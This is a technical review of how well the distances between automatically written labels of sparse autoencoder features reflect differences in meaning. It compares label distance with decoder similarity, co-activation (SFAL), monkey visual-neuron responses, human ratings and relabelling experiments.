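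$$J_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert^2, \qquad p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_{t'} J_{t'}}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The shares $p_t$ add up to 1, and their entropy $H$, in bits, is the nonlocality. $H$ is 0 if all the influence comes from one token and 3 if it comes equally from 8 tokens. Lin and colleagues used windows of 128 tokens, so the maximum is 7. They averaged $H$ over the 32 strongest firings of each feature.

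Nonlocality does seem to capture a real property of features. In another model, a version of Llama 3 8B trained for reasoning, Lin and colleagues inserted features' trigger words into unrelated text. Some features fired on the words alone, while others depended on context. In 73% to 84% of random pairs with one feature of each kind, the context-dependent feature had the higher nonlocality. The values were also fairly stable across types of text. For Gemma's layer 12, feature rankings computed from encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and Python code had an average correlation of 0.80.

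The table lists the nonlocality of five of the six chosen features and of their three nearest neighbours under each measure.

| Label of the chosen feature (shortened) | Its nonlocality | Three nearest by decoder | Three nearest by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| individuals named Robert | 0.98 | 1.81, 1.00, 1.50 | 1.00, 4.76, 3.62 |
| quality, reliability or suitability | 1.50 | 1.55, 1.40, 1.53 | 3.93, 4.07, 4.52 |
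| timing of events relative to each other | 3.01 | 3.54, 2.71, 3.42 | 3.87, 4.33, 3.86 |
| relative clauses | 3.11 | 3.46, 2.15, 4.22 | 4.59, 4.28, 4.29 |
| conditional language and uncertainty | 5.09 | 5.30, 5.41, 3.58 | 3.20, 3.36, 1.44 |

On average, the decoder neighbours in the table differ from the chosen feature by 0.5 bits and the label neighbours by 1.9 bits. However, the label neighbours are closer in topic. Those of the feature for uncertainty have labels that nearly paraphrase its own, such as "conditional statements and expressions of uncertainty". Its decoder neighbours have labels about medical procedures, inclusive language and disappointment. The sixth feature, for competition and achievements, has decoder neighbours labelled as structured data, vehicle crashes and serum levels.

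Lin and colleagues explain the spread among label neighbours with a hypothetical example. Two features could both have labels about beauty, although one fires on the word itself, a single token, and the other on a long passage describing a beautiful scene. A short label gives their shared topic but usually not how much text each feature depends on.

The labeler may not have enough text to tell the features apart. Paulo and colleagues warned that snippets of 32 tokens make it harder to identify features with complex activation patterns. A feature with a nonlocality of 5 bits draws on as much text as one that depends equally on 32 tokens, which is the length of the entire snippet.

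The feature for Robert has the most informative neighbours. One of them, labelled 'mentions of the name "Robert."', is on both lists and looks like a near-duplicate, with a nonlocality of 1.00, almost the same as the original's. The next two label neighbours share the label "references to specific individuals or names", so the label distance between them is 0, but their nonlocalities are 4.76 and 3.62. The middle halves of their values across firings overlap somewhat, so this doesn't prove that they behave differently from each other. Both differ much more clearly from the feature for Robert. The other two decoder neighbours have labels about smoking and about the word "once", which are hard to connect with Robert.

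This comparison is small and has no random baseline. In the table, 11 of the 15 label neighbours have a nonlocality between 3.6 and 4.8, regardless of which feature they are neighbours of. If most features in the layer are in that range, then the label neighbours look much like random features in their nonlocality. Random features would also differ most from the features with extreme values, and Lin and colleagues chose their six to span the range. A correlation over thousands of pairs, with random pairs for comparison, would be much more convincing.

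The lists also rank the neighbours without giving their cosines, and even the nearest decoder neighbour may not be close. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 16,000 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with a given feature. A nearest neighbour with a cosine of 0.2 would be well above chance but far from a duplicate. Low cosines could explain why so many decoder neighbours have unrelated labels.

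Lin and colleagues conclude that decoder similarity correlates better with nonlocality than label similarity does, but this doesn't make decoder similarity the better measure of meaning. Someone looking for every feature about uncertainty would want the label neighbours, whatever their nonlocality. However, a 3-bit difference in nonlocality is a good reason to doubt that two features do the same job in the network, even if their labels are identical.

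### Does decoder similarity measure shared meaning?

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* makes the strongest case for decoder similarity. It proposes that a good SAE's features should correspond one-to-one with concepts, and it treats two features as redundant if their decoder similarity is at least 0.7. It defends this choice with an argument about how SAEs train.

A language model's activation vectors cluster around an average direction. A feature whose encoder direction pointed that way would fire on almost every token, so most encoder directions end up nearly perpendicular to the average. The paper argues that an encoder direction therefore reflects the requirement that features fire rarely more than it reflects a concept.

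Training also tends to remove duplicate encoders. If two features have the same encoder direction and always fire together with equal strength, a single feature with decoder direction $d_i + d_j$ could replace them, giving the same reconstruction with one fewer active feature. But if two features have the same decoder direction and fire on different tokens, merging them wouldn't reduce the number of features active on any token. The usual training objective doesn't penalise this kind of duplication, so it can persist.

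The argument about merging is a good reason to expect redundancy in the decoders. It also makes one extreme case from the independence proof, in which two features always fire together but write in different directions, less likely in a trained SAE. The argument about angles is weaker. In the paper's measurements, the median angle to the average activation is 88 to 93 degrees for encoders and 90 to 94 degrees for decoders. If a near-right angle is a sign that encoders don't carry meaning, it is also a sign that decoders don't. Neither argument establishes the paper's premise that a decoder direction is what a feature means.

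One study tested whether features with similar decoder directions also have similar labels. It used 136 SAEs trained on several small models. A language model labelled features from the text snippets that activated them most strongly, and an embedder turned each label into a vector of 384 numbers. Over 95,206 pairs of features, the rank correlation between decoder similarity and label similarity was 0.42. When computed separately for each SAE, the correlation was positive in 130 of the 136, with a median of about 0.43. Changing the length of the snippets made little difference.

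This is the broadest direct comparison described here of the two measures, and it shows a moderate correlation of 0.42, which corresponds to about 18% shared variance in the ranks. Average label similarity rises steadily with decoder similarity, but individual pairs vary so much that, for most of them, knowing the decoder similarity would leave the label similarity quite uncertain.

Label noise could partly explain why the correlation is weak. Decoder similarity comes from fixed weights, so its reliability is 1. Spearman's correction would raise the correlation to about 0.54 if label similarity had a reliability of 0.6, and to about 0.77 if it had a reliability of 0.3. These figures are rough because the formula is for Pearson correlations, not rank correlations. Without repeated labels for the same features, we can't tell whether the two measures are only moderately related or closely related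 with a lot of noise.

The test is also somewhat circular. It uses label similarity as evidence that decoder similarity tracks meaning, while Paulo and colleagues used decoder matching to check whether labels were consistent. Both studies can be informative, but each relies on the measure that the other tests.

One example in the paper counts against equating decoder similarity with shared meaning. Two features in an SAE for Pythia-160M have a decoder similarity of 0.74 but an encoder similarity of only 0.21. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In the test text, they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times on the same token.

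The researchers then added each feature's decoder direction to the model's activations at points where neither feature was firing. Both additions raised the model's score for one chosen next token, "aim", by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61 on average), and their overall effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94. The researchers call this pattern feature sharding, in which a single direction in the network is split among several features that each fire in their own context.

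A labeler shown the activating text would presumably describe one feature as definite articles and the other as possessives, so the labels would differ even though the decoder directions would not. Both results would be correct, because the features are close to interchangeable for changing the model's output but not for finding possessives in a document.

The example is a single pair chosen to illustrate the pattern. In the paper, 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder directions consist of features that fire at largely separate positions. Labels based on activating text could therefore differ for these pairs without any labelling error.

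The features that account for the most activation may be the worst affected. The paper ranked features by their average share of the total activation and divided them into quarters. Redundant pairs in the top quarter had an average encoder similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.66 in the other three. In the median SAE, features in the top quarter also had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. If differences between encoders do lead to differences between labels, the two measures would diverge most for the features that matter most to the reconstruction, but nobody seems to have tested this.

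The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's. Decoder similarity directly measures whether two features write in the same direction. Very high similarity is a good reason to suspect the features are redundant, but it doesn't establish that they respond to the same thing.

### When the two measures disagree

Suppose two features have a decoder similarity of 0.75, but their label similarity is no higher than the unrelated-pair baseline. They could be fragments of one direction that fire on different text, or one of the labels could be wrong. Writing new labels from new snippets would help distinguish these possibilities. If the labels consistently describe different things, the features probably fire on different text, but if one label changes completely, label noise is more likely. Decoder similarity doesn't measure what features respond to, so neither result would show that it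 is misleading.

The opposite disagreement, in which two features have nearly identical labels but unrelated decoder directions, is probably far more common, since most pairs in a large dictionary have a decoder similarity close to 0. The labels may be vague, like those of the two features for "specific individuals or names". The features may respond to one topic in different ways, as in the example about beauty. Or they may respond to the same text but send different information to later layers. New labels of the same kind wouldn't help us distinguish these cases, because accurate labels could remain identical in all three. We would need to check whether each feature fires on the other's snippets, and then remove each one and compare the effects.

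A disagreement shows that the two measures are not interchangeable for that pair, but not which of them is wrong, or whether either is. Agreement is more informative, since errors in the labels and in the decoder directions have mostly separate causes. A pair that scores high on both, like the two features for Robert, is a much better candidate for a duplicate than a pair that scores high on only one. Even then, vague labels can exaggerate the agreement. Paulo and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which a significant fraction of labels could not distinguish between features with similar decoder directions.

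This cross-check isn't available between models with separate activation spaces, so label distance has to rely on other checks there.

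## Comparisons with co-activation, neural responses and human ratings

Features with related meanings should often be active in the same passages, because a text about cooking will mention food, kitchens and recipes together. *SFAL* (Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues, 2025) bases its semantic-functional alignment score on this expectation. For each feature, the score compares the features with the most similar labels to the features most often active alongside it.

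Mercorio and colleagues designed SFAL as an efficient way to grade labels. A low score counts against a feature's label, on the assumption that a good label places the feature near the features it activates with. We would like to know whether label distance does reflect co-activation, so the study is useful here even though it had a different aim.

### How SFAL compares two sets of neighbours

On the label side, Mercorio and colleagues rank the other features by label similarity and keep the top $K$. For the other side, they cut text into chunks of 256 tokens and count how often each pair of features is active in the same chunk. Let $m_{11}$ be the number of chunks in which both features are active, $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers in which only the first or only the second is, and $m_{00}$ the number in which neither is. The phi coefficient is

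$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}\,m_{00} - m_{10}\,m_{01}}{\sqrt{m_{1\bullet}\,m_{0\bullet}\,m_{\bullet 1}\,m_{\bullet 0}}}$$

where $m_{1\bullet}$ and $m_{0\bullet}$ are the numbers of chunks with and without the first feature, and $m_{\bullet 1}$ and $m_{\bullet 0}$ are the same for the second. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is 1 if the features are always active in the same chunks, 0 if they overlap no more than chance would predict, and negative if they avoid each other.

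Suppose that a feature for the verb "eat" is active in 100 of 1,000 chunks, a feature for names of foods is active in 50, and both are active in 40. Then $m_{10}$ is 60, $m_{01}$ is 10 and $m_{00}$ is 890, which gives

$$\phi = \frac{40 \times 890 - 60 \times 10}{\sqrt{100 \times 900 \times 50 \times 950}} = 0.54$$

Unlike token-by-token co-activation, phi can connect the features for "Monday" and "Tuesday", which will often be active within 256 tokens of each other.

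Phi can also be low when one feature is a special case of another. If a feature for the Dart language is active in 10 chunks, all of them among the 100 chunks with a general programming feature, phi is only 0.30, because the general feature is usually active without the specific one. The two labels may well be close, which is appropriate because the features are related in meaning.

To compare the two rankings, Mercorio and colleagues use normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure from research on search engines. In its usual form, each item on a list has a gain $g_i$, and items lower on the list count for less:

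$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible list}}$$

The paper doesn't specify $K$ or the gains. The invented example below uses phi as the gain and $K = 3$, and ranks five neighbours of the feature for "eat".

| Neighbour's label | Phi | Rank by phi | Label similarity | Rank by label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| names of foods | 0.54 | 1 | 0.55 | 3 |
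| verbs of drinking | 0.40 | 2 | 0.80 | 1 |
| restaurants and cafés | 0.30 | 3 | 0.50 | 4 |
| verbs of chewing and biting | 0.10 | 4 | 0.75 | 2 |
| closing brackets in code | 0.00 | 5 | 0.36 | 5 |

The top three by label have gains of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.54, in that order. Their DCG is 0.40/1 + 0.10/1.585 + 0.54/2 = 0.73. The best possible list has gains of 0.54, 0.40 and 0.30, for a DCG of 0.94, so the NDCG is 0.78. Moving foods from third place to first would raise it to 0.89.

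The score in this example is well below 1 even though all the labels are accurate. "Eat" is closest in meaning to other verbs for consuming things, but it appears most often with words for food. Mercorio and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a transitive verb and its direct object, which are active together but differ in meaning. They think such cases explain some of the noise in their results.

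A score of 0.78 is also less impressive than it looks, since a random ordering of these five neighbours would average 0.61. With thousands of features, most unrelated to the one in question, the random average should be close to 0. The figure for shuffled labels would still be helpful, but Mercorio and colleagues do not report it.

### Agreement with human ratings of labels

Mercorio and colleagues applied SFAL to an SAE with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B and one with about 32,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B. They used five layers of each model (0, 8, 17, 25 and the last) and counted how often features were active together over 50,000 documents from each SAE's training data. The computation took two hours on a single GPU.

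They then asked four expert raters to assess 100 features, 20 per layer. The raters read each feature's label next to the text that most strongly activated the feature, then scored the label from 1 to 4 on soundness (whether it is true of the feature) and completeness (whether it covers all or most of the important activations). The human score was the average of these ratings.

For comparison, Mercorio and colleagues also scored the labels by fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether highlighted words in a snippet match the label. The table gives each method's correlation with the human scores. SFAL appears six times because the researchers repeated it with different text embedders.

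| Method | Gemma, Pearson | Gemma, Spearman | Llama, Pearson | Llama, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| SFAL, Qwen3 8B with instruction | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| SFAL, Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| SFAL, Qwen3 4B | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| SFAL, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| SFAL, Bilingual Emb | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
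| SFAL, gte-Qwen2 7B | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

On Gemma, the best version of SFAL reached a Pearson correlation of 0.66, against 0.47 for fuzzing. On Llama, fuzzing did slightly better, with 0.59 against 0.56. Mercorio and colleagues' claim that SFAL beat fuzzing on Gemma with every embedder is true only for Pearson correlations. By Spearman's rank correlation, SFAL with gte-Qwen2 did worse than fuzzing (0.50 against 0.56), and the best version's lead fell to 0.07.

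The sample is small for such fine comparisons. With 100 features, the 95% interval is about 0.53 to 0.76 for a correlation of 0.66, and about 0.30 to 0.61 for a correlation of 0.47. SFAL's lead on Gemma may be real, but the gap on Llama is far too small to distinguish from chance. The intervals would be even wider if the 100 features were split between the two models, which is unclear from the study's description.

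The sampling also helped SFAL. Mercorio and colleagues chose features to cover the full range of SFAL scores, so that the raters would see both good and bad labels, but they didn't do the same for fuzzing scores. A wider spread in one variable tends to raise its correlation with others, so SFAL's correlations would probably be lower in a random sample of features.

The choice of embedder had a fairly small effect. The smallest Qwen3 model did almost as well as the largest on Gemma and somewhat worse on Llama. An instruction that prepares Qwen3 8B for search queries made no difference on Gemma but raised the Pearson correlation on Llama from 0.49 to 0.56. The older gte-Qwen2 was the weakest on Gemma despite having 7 billion parameters. SFAL only needs roughly the right neighbours near the top of a list, so it may hide larger differences in the distances that the embedders produce.

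Agreement among the raters was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.64 on the Gemma features and 0.57 on the Llama features. Mercorio and colleagues call this agreement substantial, but Klaus Krippendorff suggested 0.667 as the lowest value that supports tentative conclusions.

Averaging over four raters makes the human scores more reliable than these values suggest. If alpha is roughly the reliability of one rater, the average of four has a reliability of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.84 for Llama. By Spearman's formula, removing the remaining rater noise would raise SFAL's best correlations only from 0.66 to about 0.70 for Gemma and from 0.56 to about 0.61 for Llama. Rater disagreement is therefore not the main reason the correlations fall short of 1.

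### What the ratings imply for label distance

The raters judged whether a label fits its feature, not whether two features are alike, so their ratings aren't direct evidence that a small label distance means a small difference in meaning.

The study does give some indirect evidence that label distances reflect how features behave. If they didn't, the agreement between the two neighbourhoods would be random and couldn't predict human ratings. The positive correlations suggest that a feature with an accurate label tends to have label neighbours that are active in the same texts. A feature with a bad label gets the wrong neighbours, as we would expect.

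SFAL and the ratings could also rise and fall together because both depend on the kind of feature involved. A feature for chess openings is easy to label and is active alongside a tight group of other chess features whose labels all mention chess, whereas a feature for some subtle point of sentence structure is hard to label and is active alongside many unrelated features. Such differences could produce the correlation even if label distance were uninformative among features of the same kind. Comparing features of similar frequency and type would help to rule this out.

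The average agreement between the two neighbourhoods would be more direct evidence about label distance. Mercorio and colleagues plot the distribution of SFAL scores and find that they tend to be lower than fuzzing scores, which they interpret as greater selectivity. Low scores could equally mean that label neighbours and co-active neighbours are often different features. Both explanations could be true, since vague labels, verb-and-object pairs and the limits of phi would all lower the score.

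The evidence that the raters saw also has a weakness. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues warn in *Beyond Top Activations* that human evaluations usually cover only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, which makes their results unreliable. They were writing about crowd workers, and experts are presumably more careful, but even experts can't take account of text they never see. If two features had the same strongest activations but differed everywhere else, a rater would approve the same label for both.

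*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) lists randomly chosen pairs of labels from neighbouring layers, along with the correlation between the two features' activations. One pair with a correlation of 0 has labels about people or characters and about jars or containers. The labels of a pair at 0.25, about negative attributes and futile efforts, seem related. But a pair at 0.14 has labels about proper names and geographic locations, and one at 0.10 has labels about laws and general commentary. According to the paper, its labels, which were written by GPT-3.5, are often inaccurate. The list includes no ratings of the label pairs, so it provides examples of how labels relate to co-activation but does not measure the relationship.

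### Neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys

A study of real neurons comes closer to testing distances between descriptions. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) wrote short verbal descriptions of neurons in the macaque visual cortex and checked whether neurons with similar descriptions also respond similarly. They studied 438 neurons in V1, an early area that responds to edges and fine patterns, and 205 in V4, a later area that responds to combinations of shape, colour and texture.

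Lad and colleagues could not show the monkeys a million images, so they used digital twins, which are networks trained to predict each neuron's response to an image. They ran 1.2 million images through the twins and took the 15 with the strongest predicted responses for each neuron. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each image, then condensed the 15 captions into one paragraph about what the neuron responds to. Lad and colleagues call this paragraph a hypothesis. It corresponds to a feature's label but is longer.

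Lad and colleagues compared the neurons by representational similarity analysis. For each kind of description, they represented a neuron by the average vector over eight of its top images and computed the similarity of every pair of neurons. If $S^A_{jk}$ is the similarity of neurons $j$ and $k$ under description $A$, and $S^B_{jk}$ their similarity under description $B$, the alignment of the two descriptions is

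$$r_{AB} = \text{corr}_{\,j<k}\big(S^A_{jk},\; S^B_{jk}\big)$$

This correlation over pairs of neurons, 20,910 in V4 and 95,703 in V1, is the right kind of test for label distance. Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest text embedder in the SFAL study, embedded the text, and DINOv3, an image model, embedded the images. Each neuron's neural vector contains the whole population's predicted responses to that neuron's top images, so two neurons count as similar if their top images produce similar predicted activity across the population.

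| Compared with the neural responses | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of the images | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Embeddings of the captions | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Embeddings of the hypotheses | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Embeddings of new images made from the hypotheses | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Neural responses to those new images | 0.49 | 0.25 |

All these correlations are far above chance. When Lad and colleagues shuffled the neurons 10,000 times, 95% of the shuffled correlations were below about 0.03. Language carries some information about which neurons are alike, but less than images do. Similarities between hypotheses share about 13% of their variance with the neural similarities in V4 and about 5% in V1. For images, the figures are 27% in V4 and 38% in V1.

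These weak correlations are striking because the hypotheses do well when tested individually. Lad and colleagues used an image generator to make new pictures from each hypothesis. For 96.1% of the neurons in each area, the best picture produced a stronger predicted response than 95% of natural images did. Random pictures did so for fewer than 9% of neurons. So a set of descriptions can be accurate for nearly every neuron even when the distances between them only loosely reflect the neurons' responses. The raters in the SFAL study were checking the accuracy of descriptions, but label distance depends on how well the distances between descriptions reflect responses.

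V1 is the clearest example of how label distance can fail to reflect differences in neural responses. Neurons there differ in the exact angle and spacing of the lines they respond to, which are hard to put into words. Before testing a generated picture, Lad and colleagues rotated it through a full circle and kept the angle that worked best. This was reasonable because image generators are bad at drawing lines at a given angle, but it means a hypothesis could pass the test without getting the angle right. Nearly identical descriptions could pass for a neuron tuned to vertical lines and one tuned to horizontal lines, and the label distance between the neurons would then miss the main difference between them.

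The new images also help show where the information is lost. The generator worked from prompts based on the hypotheses and never saw the original pictures, yet its images matched the neural similarities better than the hypotheses did (0.43 against 0.36 in V4, and 0.34 against 0.23 in V1). Some of what distinguishes the neurons must therefore have been in the text, but the text embedder didn't give it enough weight. An image model may be better suited to visual neurons, so the size of this effect might not carry over to features of a language model.

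Condensing the captions into hypotheses reduced the correlation with neural responses from 0.51 to 0.23 in V1. It made no difference in V4, even though the similarities between hypotheses correlated at only 0.36 with those between the original captions. Perhaps the V4 hypotheses lost some relevant detail but also dropped irrelevant background, and the two effects cancelled out.

These numbers have several limitations. The neural responses are predictions, and Lad and colleagues kept only neurons that the twins predicted reasonably well, about half of those recorded in V4. The twins are themselves image networks, which may favour the image embeddings. Every description also starts from the same top images, so an unrepresentative set would affect all of them and could raise their agreement. Lad and colleagues set aside seven of the 15 images per neuron, but used them only to order the neurons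 in their charts, which doesn't affect the correlations.

### Do people find the same features alike?

No published study seems to include human ratings of how similar two labelled features of a language model are. This gap is surprising because label distance is meant to approximate difference in meaning, and human judgement is the obvious standard for that.

The closest study, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025), concerns image networks. Participants saw three sets of ten image patches, two drawn from the top 20 patches of one neuron and the third from another neuron. They picked the odd set out, gave their confidence, and rated how similar that set was to the other two in steps of 20%. The study also computed similarity by averaging the image embeddings in each set and taking the cosine between the averages.

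The computed similarities had correlations above 0.74 with the human ratings, and newer embedders agreed with the ratings better than older ones. On the odd-one-out task, the embeddings were correct in over 97% of cases, compared with 85.6% for the participants.

Dreyer and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where many people rush, so they discarded results with low accuracy or inconsistent ratings, leaving 59 of 108. The filters didn't depend on agreement with the embedder, so they didn't guarantee the correlations, but the correlations describe only the more attentive half of the participants. Each task also used a random pair of neurons, and most random pairs are probably easy to tell apart. A measure can do well on such pairs and still rank close neighbours poorly, which is the task people mostly want label distance for.

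More importantly, Dreyer and colleagues embedded the example images directly, without using labels. Their result supports using embeddings to compare examples, but it doesn't cover the step in which a labeler reduces those examples to a phrase. In the monkey study, that step and the text embedding after it accounted for a large drop in agreement.

They also point out that people's judgements of similarity may not match what the network does. Zebra stripes and the stripes of a striped boarfish are alike in meaning, but a model that has to tell the two animals apart may use them very differently. Label distance could therefore match human ratings perfectly and still be a bad measure of whether one feature could replace another.

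Other human studies look relevant but ask different questions:

- In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of interpretations for 40 single features. They agreed on whether an interpretation was acceptable for 92.5% of them.
- For *C²R* (2026), three annotators predicted where 30 features would fire from their labels. Scores based on their predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with scores from GPT-5-mini.
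- *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) did put two neurons side by side, but people chose the one whose images looked more focused on a single thing.
- *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* compared a language model's neuron patterns for concepts such as "cat" with human behavioural data. The match was about as close as the match between people, but the comparison did not involve labels.

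Anyone who runs the missing study should consider what raters tend to notice. Crowd workers who labelled features for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) often named the topic of the text, such as politics, and overlooked the grammar, such as plural nouns. If labellers have the same tendency, human ratings and label distance could agree because neither reflects grammar.

The odd-one-out task would adapt well to text. Raters could read two sets of snippets from one feature and one set from another, without seeing any labels, and the labeler could work from different snippets. Half of the feature pairs should be close neighbours, since random pairs are too easy to tell apart. Asking raters about topic and grammar separately would show which of these similarities the distance between labels captures.

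## Experiments that label the same feature more than once

If a labeler describes the same feature twice, the two labels will usually differ. A perfect measure would still put them at distance zero, because they describe the same feature. Two labels of one feature should therefore lie closer together than labels of two different features. Relabelling is the most direct test of label noise because, unlike checks against decoder directions, co-activation or human ratings, it doesn't depend on a second measure that has problems of its own.

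### What a relabelling test measures

Suppose that each of $n$ features gets two labels, $t_j^{(1)}$ from a first round of labelling and $t_j^{(2)}$ from a second. Two averages matter:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{same}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s\big(t_j^{(1)}, t_j^{(2)}\big), \qquad \bar{s}_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j \neq k} s\big(t_j^{(1)}, t_k^{(2)}\big)$$

Here $s$ is label similarity. The first average is over pairs of labels for the same feature, and the second is over pairs for different features. Every pair has one label from each round, so a difference in style between the rounds affects both averages equally.

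Here are invented similarities for three features, with first-round labels in the rows and second-round labels in the columns:

| | Dogs | Pets | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Pets | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Brackets | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.84 |

The average similarity is 0.80 between labels for the same feature and 0.50 between labels for different features. But the first label for pets is closer to the second label for dogs (0.76) than to the second label for pets (0.74). The averages hide this because they mostly reflect easy pairs like dogs and brackets. It helps to also report how often a feature's second label is the nearest one to its first, which here is two times out of three.

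The result also depends on what changed between the rounds. Repeating an identical prompt captures only the randomness in the labeler's wording. Using new snippets adds variation from which snippets were sampled, and using a second labeler adds differences in how the two labelers describe features.

Some of this variation may not be label noise, because a feature like the hypothetical one for Socrates and Los Angeles can get two different but accurate labels.

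### New snippets, new labelers and new text

The largest set of relabelling results comes from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), which mainly examines whether the scores that researchers give to labels are repeatable. The study labelled features of two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B, under several conditions and embedded the labels with E5-small-v2.

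Gemini Flash wrote most of the labels, each one or two sentences long. In one condition, it labelled each feature five times, each time from ten random snippets out of the 100 that activated the feature most. In another, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini labelled the same ten snippets. A third condition took the snippets from four collections of text: the Pile (a broad mixture that was also the SAEs' training data), a cleaned web crawl, Wikipedia and computer code. Finally, Gemini Flash paraphrased each label three times, with instructions to keep its meaning.

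The table gives the average similarity between labels of the same feature. The last two columns convert the Pythia figures into a share of the usable range, which runs from the unrelated-pair baseline (0%) to the paraphrase figure (100%). The two columns use different assumed values for the baseline.

| What changed | Pythia | Apertus | Share if baseline is 0.60 | Share if baseline is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
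| Wording only (paraphrase) | 0.942 | 0.949 | 100% | 100% |
| Snippets | 0.892 | 0.878 | 85% | 65% |
| Labeler | 0.853 | 0.841 | 74% | 37% |
| Text collection | 0.840 | 0.824 | 70% | 28% |

van der Ben and colleagues describe the similarities as high in every condition. However, they give no figure for labels of different features, so the word "high" has little to rest on. With a baseline of 0.60, new snippets would cost a label about a seventh of the usable range. With a baseline of 0.80, switching labelers would cost almost two thirds. Neither value is far-fetched, since the mean vectors that Ren and colleagues measured imply baselines of up to about 0.72 for unrelated Wikipedia sentences. Comparing each label with those of other features would settle the matter without any new labelling.

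Even without a baseline, the distances can be compared with each other. On Pythia, paraphrases of one label are 0.058 apart. They are supposed to have the same meaning, so this distance is due to wording alone. Labels from different snippets are nearly twice as far apart, at 0.108. Labels from different labelers are further apart still, at 0.147, even though both labelers saw the same text. The concern about comparing labels from different labelers is therefore justified.

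The figure for new snippets may be too favourable. Two draws of ten from a pool of 100 share one snippet on average, so they would be almost independent. But in the comparison of text collections, only 143 of 258 Pythia features had at least ten activating snippets in the sample from the Pile. If the repeated draws used the same sample, nearly half the features had fewer than ten activating snippets to draw from, so different draws must have repeated much of the same text or included text that did not activate the feature.

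The figure for text collections reflects both noise and real differences. A feature may respond to one thing in web text and another in code, and a good labeler should report each. Some features also had only a few activating snippets in one of the collections.

Label scores can't replace relabelling, because a feature's score can change a lot even when its label barely changes. One Pythia feature had five nearly identical labels, with an average similarity of 0.964. Van der Ben and colleagues scored each label by having a language model predict the feature's activations from it, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. The five scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Because the labels had hardly changed, they conclude that the text used for scoring caused the differences in score.

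### The same prompt twice

None of these conditions gives the same labeler an identical prompt more than once, which would isolate the effect of the labeler's randomness. No published study of neural features seems to report the distances between labels produced this way, although it is the easiest way to relabel a feature.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) wanted to reuse labels from Neuronpedia and checked that their own pipeline gave comparable ones. They relabelled 1,080 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small, using Neuronpedia's activation data. They used GPT-4o mini as the labeler for consistency with Neuronpedia.

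They compared the two sets by accuracy. A language model wrote sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and sentences that should not, and a label passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. Neuronpedia's labels passed 46% of the time and the new ones 48%, with overlapping confidence intervals. This shows that the two pipelines are about equally good overall, but their labels could still disagree about every feature. Embedding both sets and comparing the two labels for each feature would give a large test of label noise.

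A study from another field gives some idea of what to expect. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) asked a DeepSeek model the same 44 questions about one scientific paper in eight separate conversations. Answers to the same question had an average cosine similarity of 0.664. The average was 0.921 for the paper's publication reference and 0.750 for descriptive questions, such as what data the paper used. No single run was an outlier, so the differences in similarity came from the questions.

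The pattern probably carries over to features, but the absolute numbers don't, since the texts are different and the embedder may be too. A labeler has few ways to describe a feature that fires on the name "Robert", but many ways to summarize one whose snippets are only loosely related. If so, an average noise level for a whole SAE would be too high for some features and too low for others. Relabeling the particular features being compared would be safer.

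### The same snippets in two forms

The labeler can also receive the same snippets in a different form. A small 2026 experiment did this with 40 randomly chosen SAE features from layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the labeler throughout.

Claude wrote one set of labels from the five snippets that activated each feature most. It wrote a second set from descriptions of the model's activations, without seeing the snippets. To get these descriptions, the experimenter cut off each of the same five snippets at the token where the feature was strongest and took the model's activation vector at that token. A natural language autoencoder, an Anthropic method in which a model learns to describe activation vectors in ordinary language, then put each vector into words. Claude received the five descriptions, each with the strength of the feature's activation. A variant of this second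 method produced a third set of labels.

The experimenter embedded the labels from the first two methods, looked for features whose two labels were furthest apart, and examined one of these features. Claude's label from the snippets was about parts of the word "Redbubble" and common function words in instructions for using Redbubble, a website that sells print-on-demand products. Its label from the verbal descriptions was "E-commerce product listing and selling guide content patterns".

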